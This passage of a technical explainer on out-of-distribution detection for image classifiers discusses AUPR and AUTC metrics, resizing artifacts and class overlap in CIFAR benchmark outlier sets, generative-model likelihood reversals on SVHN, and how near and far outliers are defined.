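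| Outliers per ID image | AUROC | AUPR | AUPR of random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 90.5% | 91.5% | 50% |
| 1 to 5 | 90.5% | 75.2% | 16.7% |
| 1 to 999 | 90.5% | 35.6% | 0.1% |

The detector ranks the images the same way in every row. Even the last AUPR is probably too high, because it depends on seven outliers scoring above every ID image, and 20 ID images are too few to rule out that one of the next 20,000 would score above 78.

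Hendrycks and colleagues used one outlier for every five ID images in all of their outlier exposure tests, so random scores would give an AUPR of about 16.7%, not 50%. The MSP baseline for CIFAR-10 had an average AUPR of 59.2%, which looks poor beside its AUROC of 89.3% but is more than three times the random level. They included AUPR because it takes the rarity of anomalies into account, but it reflects only their rarity in the test. A ratio of 1 to 5 may be more realistic than 1 to 1, but it is still far from 1 to 999.

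In many other benchmarks, the ratio of ID images to outliers simply follows from the sizes of the datasets. Zhang and colleagues test ImageNet detectors with 45,000 ID images and either 49,000 outliers from SSB-hard, a set of photographs from ImageNet's larger collection, or 5,879 from NINCO. With outliers as the positive class, random scores would have an AUPR of about 52% on SSB-hard and 12% on NINCO. A lower AUPR on NINCO therefore wouldn't show that its images are harder to detect.

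AUPR, like FPR95, depends on which group is positive. Papers often call the two versions AUPR-In and AUPR-Out. Hendrycks and Gimpel report both and print the value for random scores beside each, which helps readers see how the proportion of outliers affects AUPR. Their digit classifier had an AUROC of 85% and an AUPR-In of 86% against printed characters. When they pooled those characters with four other kinds of outliers, AUROC rose to 91% but AUPR-In fell to 76%. The pooled outliers were easier to detect on average, but there were now four times as many outliers as digits, so the AUPR-In for random scores had dropped from 50% to 20%.

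### What AUROC leaves out about the threshold

AUROC includes thresholds that nobody would use. In the example, the ten ID images with the lowest scores account for 195 of the 362 correctly ordered pairs. The order of those pairs matters only at thresholds that flag at least half of all ID images. A new detector could raise its AUROC by ordering more of them correctly without improving at any practical threshold.

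AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is also the same for a detector that gives every ID image 0.10 and every outlier 0.90 as for one that gives them 0.50 and 0.51. Almost any threshold works for the first detector, but a small error in choosing the threshold could make the second flag everything or nothing.

The area under the threshold curve (AUTC), a metric introduced in 2023, is meant to capture this difference. It uses the two error rates, the FPR and the share of outliers missed (the false negative rate, or FNR), but plots each against the threshold itself. After rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, we average the areas under the two curves:

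$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\int_0^1 \text{FPR}(t)\,dt + \int_0^1 \text{FNR}(t)\,dt\right)$$

A lower AUTC is better. With the two detectors' scores unchanged, AUTC is 0.10 for the wide gap and 0.495 for the narrow one. The metric is sometimes used in practice, and pytorch-ood calculates it along with AUROC.

The formula can be simplified, which also shows its main weakness. The area under the FPR curve is just the average ID score $\bar S_{\text{ID}}$, and the area under the FNR curve is one minus the average outlier score $\bar S_{\text{out}}$. So

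$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 - (\bar S_{\text{out}} - \bar S_{\text{ID}})}{2}$$

AUTC therefore depends only on the gap between two averages, and that gap depends on how we rescale the scores. In the example, mapping the lowest score (2) to 0 and the highest (90) to 1 gives an AUTC of 0.26. If the most unusual outlier had scored 1,000 instead of 90, it would be even easier to detect, and the ranking would be the same. But rescaling would push all the other scores near zero, and AUTC would worsen to 0.46, close to the 0.5 of a detector whose two averages are equal.

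More generally, stretching or compressing the scores can change AUTC but not AUROC, even though the decisions stay the same if the threshold moves with the scores. AUROC is therefore better for comparing detectors whose scores have different units, such as a probability and a distance in feature space. A few points from the ROC curve are probably more useful than either area for choosing a threshold. For example, a developer who can tolerate a 1% false alarm rate needs to know how many outliers the detector catches at that rate.

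### How precise is FPR95?

FPR95 is an estimate from a limited number of images. In the missed-outlier version, each outlier is either accepted or flagged. Rozumnyi and colleagues treat these outcomes like coin tosses that come up "accepted" with probability $p$. For $n$ outliers and a fixed threshold, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \leq \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

The limit on the right holds because $p(1-p)$ is at most 1/4, reached at $p = 1/2$. For their 655 outliers, the limit is 1.95 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends less than 3.9 points either way. Halving the standard error takes four times as many outliers, and with 10,000 outliers it is at most 0.5 points.

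They checked the calculation by drawing 655 random images from each of the larger outlier sets they had compared with their own, 1,000 times per set. The average FPR95 of these samples was within 0.13 points of the full set's, and the standard deviation was between 1.39 and 1.80 points. A small outlier set therefore makes FPR95 noisier but doesn't push it up or down. The noise is small compared with the differences between their outlier sets, but about as large as some of the gaps between detectors. On their set, the best detector for a ResNet-50 classifier was 2.1 points ahead of the next best. Both detectors scored the same images, so their errors partly cancel in a comparison, and a fair test would count the images on which the two disagree.

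The formula assumes that the threshold is fixed. That is reasonable here, where the threshold comes from 48,365 ID images. It is less reasonable for the false-alarm version, whose threshold depends on the few outliers with the lowest scores, however many ID images there are. With 655 outliers, about 33 fall below the threshold. In our example, only one does, and changing a single outlier's score from 21 to 45 would reduce the false-alarm FPR95 from 50% to 10%.

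The formula also accounts only for variation from the choice of images, which it treats as independent draws. A test on 10,000 photographs of five kinds of object can therefore seem very precise, even though it reveals little about a sixth kind. The formula leaves out differences between classifiers trained in the same way, which more test images wouldn't remove. When Zhang and colleagues trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers and tested them on outliers that resemble the training classes, the standard deviation of AUROC was 0.25 points for MSP but 2.40 for the Mahalanobis distance.

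## What was wrong with the early dataset pairs?

From about 2017 to 2021, researchers usually trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and took outliers from a short list of other sources. CIFAR images are 32 by 32 pixels, so the outliers had to be that size too.

| Outliers | What they show | How they reach 32 × 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | House numbers | Already that size |
| Tiny ImageNet | Objects in 200 classes | Cropped or shrunk from 64 × 64 |
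| LSUN | Scenes such as bedrooms and churches | Cropped or shrunk from large photographs |
| iSUN, Places365 | Scenes | Shrunk from large photographs |
| Textures | Surface patterns | Shrunk from large photographs |
| Noise | Random pixel values | Generated at that size |

These pairs were convenient. A CIFAR classifier trains quickly, anyone can download the outliers, and the dataset an image comes from serves as its label. Liang and colleagues, who introduced ODIN, also released versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet at the right size. Once a few papers had reported results on those files, later authors could compare their numbers with earlier ones by using the same files.

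By 2020, some scores on the early dataset pairs were almost perfect. In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested how well three published detectors could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from shrunken Tiny ImageNet images, and got AUROCs between 99.5% and 99.9%. They then showed that much of this success had little to do with the content of the images.

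### How resizing left a trace

To shrink a photograph, a program replaces several pixels with one. Nearest-neighbour interpolation keeps one of the original pixels and discards those around it, while bilinear interpolation blends nearby pixels. Suppose a row of eight pixels in a patch of grass has brightness 80, 160, 120, 60, 150, 90, 70 and 170, and we want to halve its length.

1. Keeping the first pixel of each pair gives 80, 120, 150, 70.
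2. Averaging each pair gives 120, 90, 120, 120.
3. The squared differences between neighbours add up to 8,900 in the first row and 1,800 in the second.

The first row is about five times as rough, although both rows show the same grass. The effect can be stronger for a large photograph. If the photograph is 320 pixels wide, nearest-neighbour interpolation keeps one pixel in every hundred, so the result looks grainy.

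CIFAR's pictures are smoother than the grainy OOD pictures they were paired with. The early layers of an image network respond to contrasts between adjacent pixels, so a grainy picture can produce unusual activations, which then affect the features and the OOD score. A detector can therefore flag a grainy picture whatever it shows. It would probably flag a grainy photograph of a truck as readily as one of a church, even though trucks are a CIFAR-10 class.

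Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, tested how far graininess alone could go. They measured the roughness of an image by its total variation, which adds up the squared differences between all pairs of neighbouring pixels $\mathcal{N}$:

$$\text{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{N}} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

Their "smoothness score" measures how far an image's total variation is from the average for the training images. It uses no neural network and no information about which objects the image contains. It reached AUROCs of 95.7% on LSUN and 90.5% on Tiny ImageNet, using the files that Liang and colleagues had released.

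Tack and colleagues then built replacements with a standard resizing function from PyTorch. LSUN (FIX) has 1,000 images from each of ten scene classes. ImageNet (FIX) has 10,000 images from a 30-class subset of ImageNet, excluding four classes, such as airliner and ambulance, that overlap with CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROC in percent with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset. The rotation detector learns to predict how far an image has been rotated, and CSI learns to distinguish each image from other images and from rotated copies of itself.

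| Detector | LSUN, old | LSUN (FIX) | ImageNet, old | ImageNet (FIX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness score | 95.7 | 44.1 | 90.5 | 52.8 |
| Rotation prediction | 89.2 | 77.7 | 90.5 | 83.2 |
| CSI, trained without class labels | 97.5 | 90.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 |
| MSP on an ordinary classifier | 90.7 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 87.4 |

The smoothness score did better than both rotation prediction and MSP on the old LSUN files, but no better than guessing on the new ones. The trained detectors also did worse on the new files. MSP lost 3.2 points on LSUN and rotation prediction lost 11.5, so the gap between detectors on the old files differed from the gap on clean images. CSI's lead over MSP on LSUN shrank from 6.8 points to 2.8.

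The new sets use different photographs as well as better resizing, so we can't attribute the whole drop to graininess. Yang and colleagues came closer to isolating its effect by changing the Tiny ImageNet outliers one step at a time. The figures below give the missed-outlier version of FPR95, in percent. The MCD detector trains two classifiers to disagree about outliers.

| Tiny ImageNet outliers | ODIN | Energy | MCD |
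|---|---|---|---|
| Test images, nearest-neighbour resizing | 0.46 | 1.56 | 0.01 |
| Validation images, nearest-neighbour resizing | 14.3 | 22.8 | 59.1 |
| Validation images, bilinear resizing | 49.9 | 45.6 | 61.5 |
| The same, with known-class images counted as ID | 55.0 | 50.6 | 68.6 |

Only the resizing differs between the second and third rows, and it accounts for 35.6 of the 54.5 points that ODIN lost overall. The paper's own detector also got worse over the four steps, from 12.3% to 48.3%.

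The first step is harder to explain. The images came from the same dataset and went through the same kind of resizing, yet MCD went from detecting almost all the outliers to missing most of them. Yang and colleagues report in another experiment that MCD overfits the outliers it trains on, and here it may have similarly overfit peculiarities of the original test files.

### Known classes among the outliers

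The last row of that table covers a separate fault, overlapping classes. Tiny ImageNet includes Chihuahuas, golden retrievers and Persian cats, and CIFAR-10 has dog and cat classes, yet the standard test counted all of Tiny ImageNet as outliers.

Yang and colleagues relabelled the images in two stages. They first listed the outlier classes that match a CIFAR class and marked every image in them as in-distribution. They then searched the remaining classes by hand, because a picture labelled as an unrelated object may also contain a dog. They found CIFAR-10 classes in 1,207 of 10,000 Tiny ImageNet images, 1,305 of 36,500 Places365 images and only 2 of 10,000 LSUN images. They found none in SVHN or Textures.

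The overlap is larger for CIFAR-100, affecting 2,502 Tiny ImageNet images, 2,429 LSUN images and 2,727 Places365 images. CIFAR-100 has classes such as bed, chair and bridge, which appear in photographs of rooms and landscapes, so about a quarter of the LSUN images used as outliers were in fact in-distribution.

Contamination limits the scores of even a detector that correctly recognises the content of every image. Suppose such a detector accepted 95% of the images showing a CIFAR-10 class, from either dataset. It would accept about 1,147 of the 1,207 known-class images in Tiny ImageNet, so its FPR95 would be about 11.5% even if it rejected every true outlier. Its AUROC would be about 94%, because it would score the known-class images the same way as ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

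ODIN's FPR95 of 0.46% was far better than that supposedly perfect result, because ODIN accepted only 46 of the 10,000 images. If the original test files contained about as many known-class images as the relabelled set, ODIN must have rejected at least 96% of those known-class images. Its near-perfect score was therefore evidence that it was using something other than the images' content.

For ODIN and energy, relabelling changed the scores much less than the change in resizing did, raising FPR95 by about 5 points and AUROC by half a point or less. For MCD, relabelling had the larger effect, adding 7.1 points to FPR95, compared with 2.4 for the change in resizing. On the repaired sets, the ranking of detectors depended on the metric. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and six repaired outlier sets, MSP had a higher average AUROC (89.3%) than ODIN (82.0%) or energy (83.8%), but it also had the worst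 FPR95 of the three, at 58.3% compared with 52.0% for ODIN and 50.0% for energy.

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues delete the overlapping images from the CIFAR-10 tests, 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365, whereas Yang and colleagues move such images into the in-distribution group. Both approaches remove the labelling error, but moving the images also requires the detector to accept an ImageNet dog as in-distribution, which is harder and introduces some covariate shift.

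Neither method settles every case. Yang and colleagues treat CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as having no classes in common. But CIFAR-100 has a pickup truck class, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, and CIFAR-10 has classes for automobiles and trucks. Whether a pickup truck is a truck depends on what the classifier's users mean by "truck". In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) consider some CIFAR-100 animals and vehicles to overlap with CIFAR-10, and say that CIFAR-100 is strictly speaking not entirely out-of-distribution. ImageNet's outlier sets have the same problem on a larger scale.

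### The CIFAR-10 and SVHN reversal

SVHN needs no resizing and shares no classes with CIFAR-10, but it produced a strange result with generative models, which learn from images without class labels. Such a model assigns a likelihood $p(x)$ to each image and is trained to maximize the likelihood of the training images. An image with low likelihood ought to be unusual, so $-\log p(x)$ seems a natural OOD score.

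In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tried this with Glow, a generative model that can calculate the likelihood exactly. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and compared the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 test images and SVHN house numbers. They reported results in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 averaged 3.46 and SVHN averaged 2.39. On average, Glow therefore assigned a higher likelihood to house numbers, which were not in its training data, than to test images from the dataset it was trained on.

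The gap is large, about 3,300 bits per image, because a colour picture of this size has 3,072 pixel values. The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods was shifted upwards, so a few odd images didn't cause the gap. The same thing happened with two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, and with other pairs of datasets. Models trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits, and a Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave higher likelihoods to house numbers.

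Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models barely changed the gap. Swapping the datasets removed the problem, because a model trained on SVHN didn't give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than SVHN. "CIFAR-10 against SVHN" and "SVHN against CIFAR-10" are therefore different tests, though they use the same images.

Hendrycks and colleagues independently found the same reversal with PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. Trained on CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 15.8% on SVHN, far worse than guessing. Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC to 84.2%. But the original score detected Gaussian noise perfectly, so the reversed score would have an AUROC of 0% there.

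The classifier-based baseline, MSP, did not have this problem and reached an AUROC of 91.8% on SVHN in the same paper. Training PixelCNN++ on an extra collection of outliers raised its AUROC to 75.8%, still well below MSP's.

### Why the likelihoods were reversed

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the reversal by the spread of the pixel values. SVHN's pixel values have roughly the same means as CIFAR-10's but smaller variances, so SVHN, in their phrase, "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. A bell curve is highest in the middle, so numbers that cluster there have a higher average density than numbers drawn from the curve itself.

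Their argument approximates the log-likelihood by a quadratic around the shared mean. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\log p$ there, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of each dataset's pixel values, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR}}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Tr}\{H(\Sigma_{\text{SVHN}} - \Sigma_{\text{CIFAR}})\}$$

The second derivatives are negative near a peak. SVHN has the smaller variance in all three colour channels, so the differences in variance are also negative and the right-hand side is positive. They showed that this holds for a simplified version of Glow, whatever weights the model has learned. They also tested the idea directly by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which reduces the variance, and the likelihood of both datasets went up.

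The derivation doesn't cover the standard Glow model, and the paper calls the approximation crude. But the derivation does account for the asymmetry, because the CIFAR-10 distribution doesn't lie within the SVHN distribution.

Serrà and colleagues attribute the reversal to image complexity instead. They gave images from twelve datasets to a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Pictures of a single flat colour had the highest likelihoods, followed by handwritten characters on plain backgrounds, and random noise had the lowest. They then averaged the pixels of noise images in larger and larger blocks until each image was one flat colour, and the likelihood rose at every step.

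To measure complexity, they compressed each image without loss and recorded the size of the file. For models trained on CIFAR-10, file size and likelihood had correlations between −0.90 and −0.96. This suggested a correction. If $L(x)$ is the compressed size in bits per dimension, and the likelihood is in the same units, the corrected score is

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

A compressor works as a general model of images, not specialised in any dataset. The score is therefore high when describing an image takes more bits with the trained model than with the compressor. The trained model gives a flat-colour picture a high likelihood, but the picture also compresses to almost nothing, so the correction can cancel the effect of the high likelihood.

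On SVHN, the correction raised AUROC from 8.3% to 92.9% for PixelCNN++ and from 8.3% to 95.0% for Glow. These figures depend on a modern compressor called FLIF. With the older PNG format, both models reached only 78.7%.

The correction helped much less with outliers that resemble CIFAR-10. PixelCNN++'s AUROC rose only from 52.6% to 53.5% on CIFAR-100, and it fell from 64.2% to 58.9% on Tiny ImageNet. Glow's corrected score reached 73.6% on CIFAR-100, but some of that probably reflects the difference between images the model has trained on and images it hasn't, because Serrà and colleagues compared outliers with CIFAR-10's training images. When they compared CIFAR-10's own test images with its training images, the same score had an AUROC of 61.8%.

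*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) offers a third explanation, based on backgrounds. It treats an image as a background plus a meaningful part, such as a shoe, and assumes for simplicity that the two are independent. The image's likelihood is then the product of the likelihoods of the two parts, and the background can dominate it if it covers most of the pixels.

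Their clearest evidence comes from a PixelCNN++ model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, and tested on MNIST digits, which leave more of the image black. The share of black pixels in an image correlated with its log-likelihood at 0.85, and maps of each pixel's contribution showed that the background supplied most of the log-likelihood.

To cancel the background, they trained a second model on copies of the training images in which they had replaced a random share of the pixel values, usually 10% to 20%. This destroys the shapes but keeps the general statistics, so the second model learns mostly about backgrounds. The score is the logarithm of the first model's likelihood divided by the second's, and low values mark outliers. AUROC rose from 9.1% to 99.6% for clothing against digits, and from 9.5% to 93.1% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

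The method needs more preparation than compression does. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, notes that users of the method have to identify the background statistics of their data and train a model of them. Ren and colleagues also needed validation outliers to choose the amount of damage. For the SVHN test, they used greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 images.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) propose that it is a mistake to expect familiar images to have the highest likelihoods. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but almost every sequence we see has about 600 heads. They suggest that house numbers are like the sequence of all heads, so their test flags unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually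 low ones. It worked on several of the difficult pairs, but Serrà and colleagues list an AUROC of only 42% for it on CIFAR-10 against SVHN when it judged two images at a time.

These explanations overlap, and the experiments don't fully separate them. A picture with little variation or a large blank background also compresses well. Averaging blocks of noise makes the noise simpler, as Serrà and colleagues intended, but it also pulls the pixel values towards mid-grey, which reduces their variance. In all these accounts, the likelihood depended heavily on properties unrelated to whether a picture shows a dog or a digit. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models too, so the problem extends beyond the models of 2018.

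The reversal also casts doubt on SVHN as a test for classifiers. In the PNG results of Serrà and colleagues, house numbers compress to smaller files than CIFAR-10 pictures do in about 92% of comparisons. A detector that flagged small PNG files would have an AUROC of about 92% on this pair, roughly the same as MSP, so a good result on SVHN can't show whether MSP relies on simplicity. File size doesn't help separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, where its AUROC is 48%.

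### Which pairs remain in use

Researchers still use many of these images, often in repaired versions. OpenOOD v1.5 tests CIFAR classifiers on SVHN, Textures, Places365 and Tiny ImageNet, with the overlapping images removed. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the setting that Yang and colleagues introduced. The 2022 comparison of nearest-neighbour distance with other scores still included LSUN and iSUN among its outliers. A result on "LSUN" or "Tiny ImageNet" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers report which files they used and how they resized them.

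Even with better resizing and relabelling, the remaining sets differ in how informative they are. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, judged some benchmarks too trivial to be useful and found that others contain outliers a classifier has practically no way to detect. In their experiments, the choice of in-distribution and outlier data affected the results more than the choice of detector.

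## How much harder are near outliers than far ones?

Results vary between dataset pairs partly because some outliers resemble the training classes more than others do. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, researchers call CIFAR-10's automobiles and cats near-OOD because they resemble training classes such as pickup trucks and tigers. House numbers from SVHN don't resemble these classes, so they are called far-OOD. Most researchers expect near-OOD images to be harder to detect. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) puts the best published AUROC for CIFAR-100 classifiers at close to 99% on SVHN but only about 85% on CIFAR-10.

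That comparison involves only two outlier sets. To say whether near outliers are harder in general, we need a definition of "near", and researchers use several.

### How researchers define near and far

The most common definition distinguishes near outliers from far ones by meaning. For CIFAR classifiers, Zhang and colleagues count Tiny ImageNet and the other CIFAR dataset as near because they show specific objects, such as bottles and apples. They count digits, textures and scenes as far. These far sets also differ from CIFAR in low-level statistics, so they combine semantic shift with covariate shift.

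Researchers can disagree about how close two datasets are in meaning. Zhang and colleagues treat CIFAR-100 as near for a CIFAR-10 classifier, while *FlowCon* (2024) calls the same pair a mixture of near and far because the two datasets share classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, measure the distance instead. They use CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to compare each outlier set with the training classes, and then cluster the sets into near, mid and far. Their method places SVHN in the mid group for CIFAR classifiers but in the far group for Tiny ImageNet classifiers.

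The held-out classes used in open-set recognition are another source of near outliers, because they differ little from the training classes in anything but class. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual splits, which Neal and colleagues introduced in 2018. In one, researchers train on six CIFAR-10 classes and test on the other four. In another, they train on 20 Tiny ImageNet classes and test on the remaining 180. They average the results over five such divisions of the classes.

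Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, recommend holding out one class at a time, which for CIFAR-10 means training ten classifiers on nine classes each. But a held-out class may not resemble any known class. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) deals with this by using CIFAR-100's superclasses, groups of five related classes. Its classifiers train on two classes from each group, so each of the 60 unknown classes has two known relatives. Zhang and colleagues object that splitting a dataset leaves fewer known and unknown classes and makes the test less realistic.

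Winkens and colleagues proposed a definition based on confusion in 2020, which *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) restates. Several classifiers look at every image $x$ in an outlier set $D$, and $c_k(x)$ is the average probability they give to known class $k$. The confusion log probability is

$$\text{CLP}_k = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} c_k(x)\right)$$

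The 2022 paper uses a cut-off log probability of −6.5, or an average probability of about 0.15%. A pair of known and outlier datasets is far if even the most confusable known class averages less than that, near if every known class averages more, and mixed otherwise. The classifiers used for this measurement must be trained on the outlier classes too, because an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier divides all its probability among the 100 known classes. At least one of those classes would average 1% or more, so no outlier set could be far.

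### Difficulty for a particular classifier

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, define difficulty separately for each classifier:

1. Start with the classes of ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1k. Remove the known classes and any that overlap with them, such as "bear", which includes the known class "brown bear".
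2. For each remaining class, average the classifier's top probability over 150 images. A high average means that the class is hard for MSP to detect.
3. Sort the classes by this average and form groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes.
4. Choose 11 groups, from the easiest to the hardest, and measure AUROC on 50 different images per class.

They did this for 525 classifiers. AUROC fell as the difficulty level rose and was close to chance at the hardest level. Some of the hard classes are also close in meaning to known ones. Every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroy butterflies as monarchs, a known class that lacks the viceroy's black line across the hindwing.

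AUROC falls largely because of how the groups are chosen. The hardest group consists of the classes on which the classifier was most confident, so MSP is bound to do badly there. Testing on new images shows only that the classes weren't hard by chance. The difficulty levels are more useful for choosing a detector, because Galil and colleagues found that a detector can improve detection at some levels and worsen it at others.

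Outliers that are hard for one classifier to detect may be easier for another. ImageNet-O, an earlier outlier set, contains images chosen because a ResNet-50 classifier using MSP detected them poorly. All the other classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested did better on it than ResNet-50, many of them much better.

### When detector results define the groups

Zhang and colleagues use detector results to separate near outliers from far ones for ImageNet, because its 1,000 classes are too varied for a clear division by meaning. They put SSB-hard and NINCO in the near group, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O in the far group. They then report that AUROC is often much lower on the near group, "meaning that the two groups indeed present distinct level of difficulty".

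Comparing the difficulty of near and far sets is circular because Zhang and colleagues put the harder sets in the near group. We can still use the results to measure how large the difference is and to check whether a new detector does poorly on the same sets as older ones. But we can't use them to determine whether resemblance to the known classes causes the difficulty.

Circular definitions of nearness can also produce false findings. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) retracts an earlier claim that detectors without labels fall further behind a labelled classifier as outliers get nearer. The claim rested on a correlation of −0.79, but the measure of nearness was itself a detector's AUROC. With a distance that didn't depend on any detector, the correlation was −0.035.

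The CIFAR benchmarks are a fairer test because Zhang and colleagues chose the near and far groups by meaning before looking at scores. The table gives average AUROC in percent.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 80.9 | 79.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 58.7 | 69.4 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 75.0 | 81.7 |

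On CIFAR-10, near outliers are harder for all four scores, but only by about 3 to 6 points. On CIFAR-100, MSP does worse on far outliers (77.76%) than on near ones (80.27%). The difference is several times the standard deviation between training runs, so it is unlikely to be noise. At least one of the digit, texture or scene sets that Zhang and colleagues label as far is therefore harder for MSP than one of the near sets.

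On CIFAR-100, the two scores that use only the logits do better on near outliers than on far ones, while the two that use the features do better on far outliers. This is possibly because a cat resembles several CIFAR-100 classes, such as tiger, lion and leopard, and the classifier may divide its probability among them, which lowers the top probability. A texture might strongly activate only one class, even though its features as a whole are unusual. The reversal also occurs outside this benchmark. *FlowCon* reports that, with one type of network, post-hoc detectors did somewhat better on near outliers than on far ones.

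### Semantic distance without detector scores

Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to vary how closely unknown classes resemble known ones while keeping other differences small. Its ImageNet part uses ImageNet's category tree, in which an elephant is a kind of mammal and a mammal is a kind of animal. They measured the distance between two classes by the length of the path between them in the tree. They then summed each unknown class's distances to all 1,000 known classes and used the totals to choose 1,000 "Easy" and 1,000 "Hard" classes.

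With the maximum logit as the score, a ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 78.7% on the Easy classes and 72.8% on the Hard ones. The classes were chosen without using a detector, so this gap is evidence that unknown classes closer in meaning are harder to detect. The number of unknown classes mattered much less. When Vaze and colleagues increased it from 1,000 randomly chosen classes to 10,000, AUROC fell by about 0.6 points.

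However, the total distance is a rough measure of nearness. An unknown butterfly might be almost identical to one known butterfly but far from the other 999 classes. It could then have a larger total distance than a class moderately close to many known classes, even though the butterfly would probably be harder to detect.

The benchmark's other parts use more specific descriptions. Its bird dataset records 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Vaze and colleagues trained on 100 species and ranked the others by how many attributes they shared with a known species. AUROC was 88.3% on the easy species and 79.3% on the harder ones. For aircraft, the figures were 90.7% and 82.3%. Across the ImageNet, bird and aircraft tests, AUROC was about 6 to 9 points lower for outliers closer in meaning to the known classes.

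### Does a more accurate classifier detect more outliers?

Vaze and colleagues also found that, on the usual held-out-class splits, classifiers that label known classes more accurately tend to be better at detecting unknown ones. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. They suggest that accurate classifiers tend to have more trustworthy probabilities, which would make low confidence a better sign of an unknown class.

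The correlation of 0.95 is probably inflated because it pools different datasets. Classification and outlier detection are both easy on MNIST and both hard on Tiny ImageNet, which would produce a correlation even if accuracy made no difference to detection within either dataset. The ImageNet results avoid this problem by testing different classifiers on the same images. The correlation there was 0.88 for the Hard classes and 0.63 for the Easy ones. Among ResNets alone, it was 0.99 or higher for both.

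Training better classifiers was alone enough to raise the MSP baseline's AUROC on the Tiny ImageNet split from 57.7% to 82.7%. The changes were longer training, more varied image augmentation and label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence. The same changes raised a specialised open-set method's AUROC from 78.2% to 82.5%. Much of the apparent advantage of specialised methods had therefore come from comparing them with poorly trained classifiers.

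Accuracy is a weaker predictor of detection performance across different kinds of network. Zhang and colleagues tested two transformers with ImageNet accuracies of about 81%, compared with 76% for a ResNet-50, and found that the transformers had no clear advantage in detection.

### What "near" means after pretraining

Fort and colleagues got much better results on near outliers by using vision transformers pretrained on a larger dataset, ImageNet-21k. They fine-tuned the transformers on CIFAR-100, then tested them with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, using the Mahalanobis distance and MSP.

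| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) | AUROC, Mahalanobis (%) | AUROC, MSP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (ViT-B/16) | 91.0 | 95.5 | 91.9 |
| Transformer with ResNet layers | 91.7 | 96.2 | 92.1 |
| Large ResNet (BiT R101x3) | 91.6 | 90.1 | 83.7 |
| Smaller ResNet (BiT R50x1) | 87.0 | 81.7 | 81.2 |

The best AUROC was 96%, up from 85% for the previous best detector, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 15% to 4%. Fort and colleagues also tried the task themselves, picking out CIFAR-10 images from a mixture of the two datasets, and estimated human performance at 96%.

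The type of network mattered. The large ResNet had the same pretraining data as ViT-B/16 and was slightly more accurate, but its Mahalanobis AUROC was more than 5 points lower. Pretraining with labels also helped. Fort and colleagues stopped training a transformer pretrained with labels early, so that its accuracy would be similar to that of one pretrained on the same images without labels. The transformer pretrained with labels reached 93.1%, compared with 88.8% for the other.

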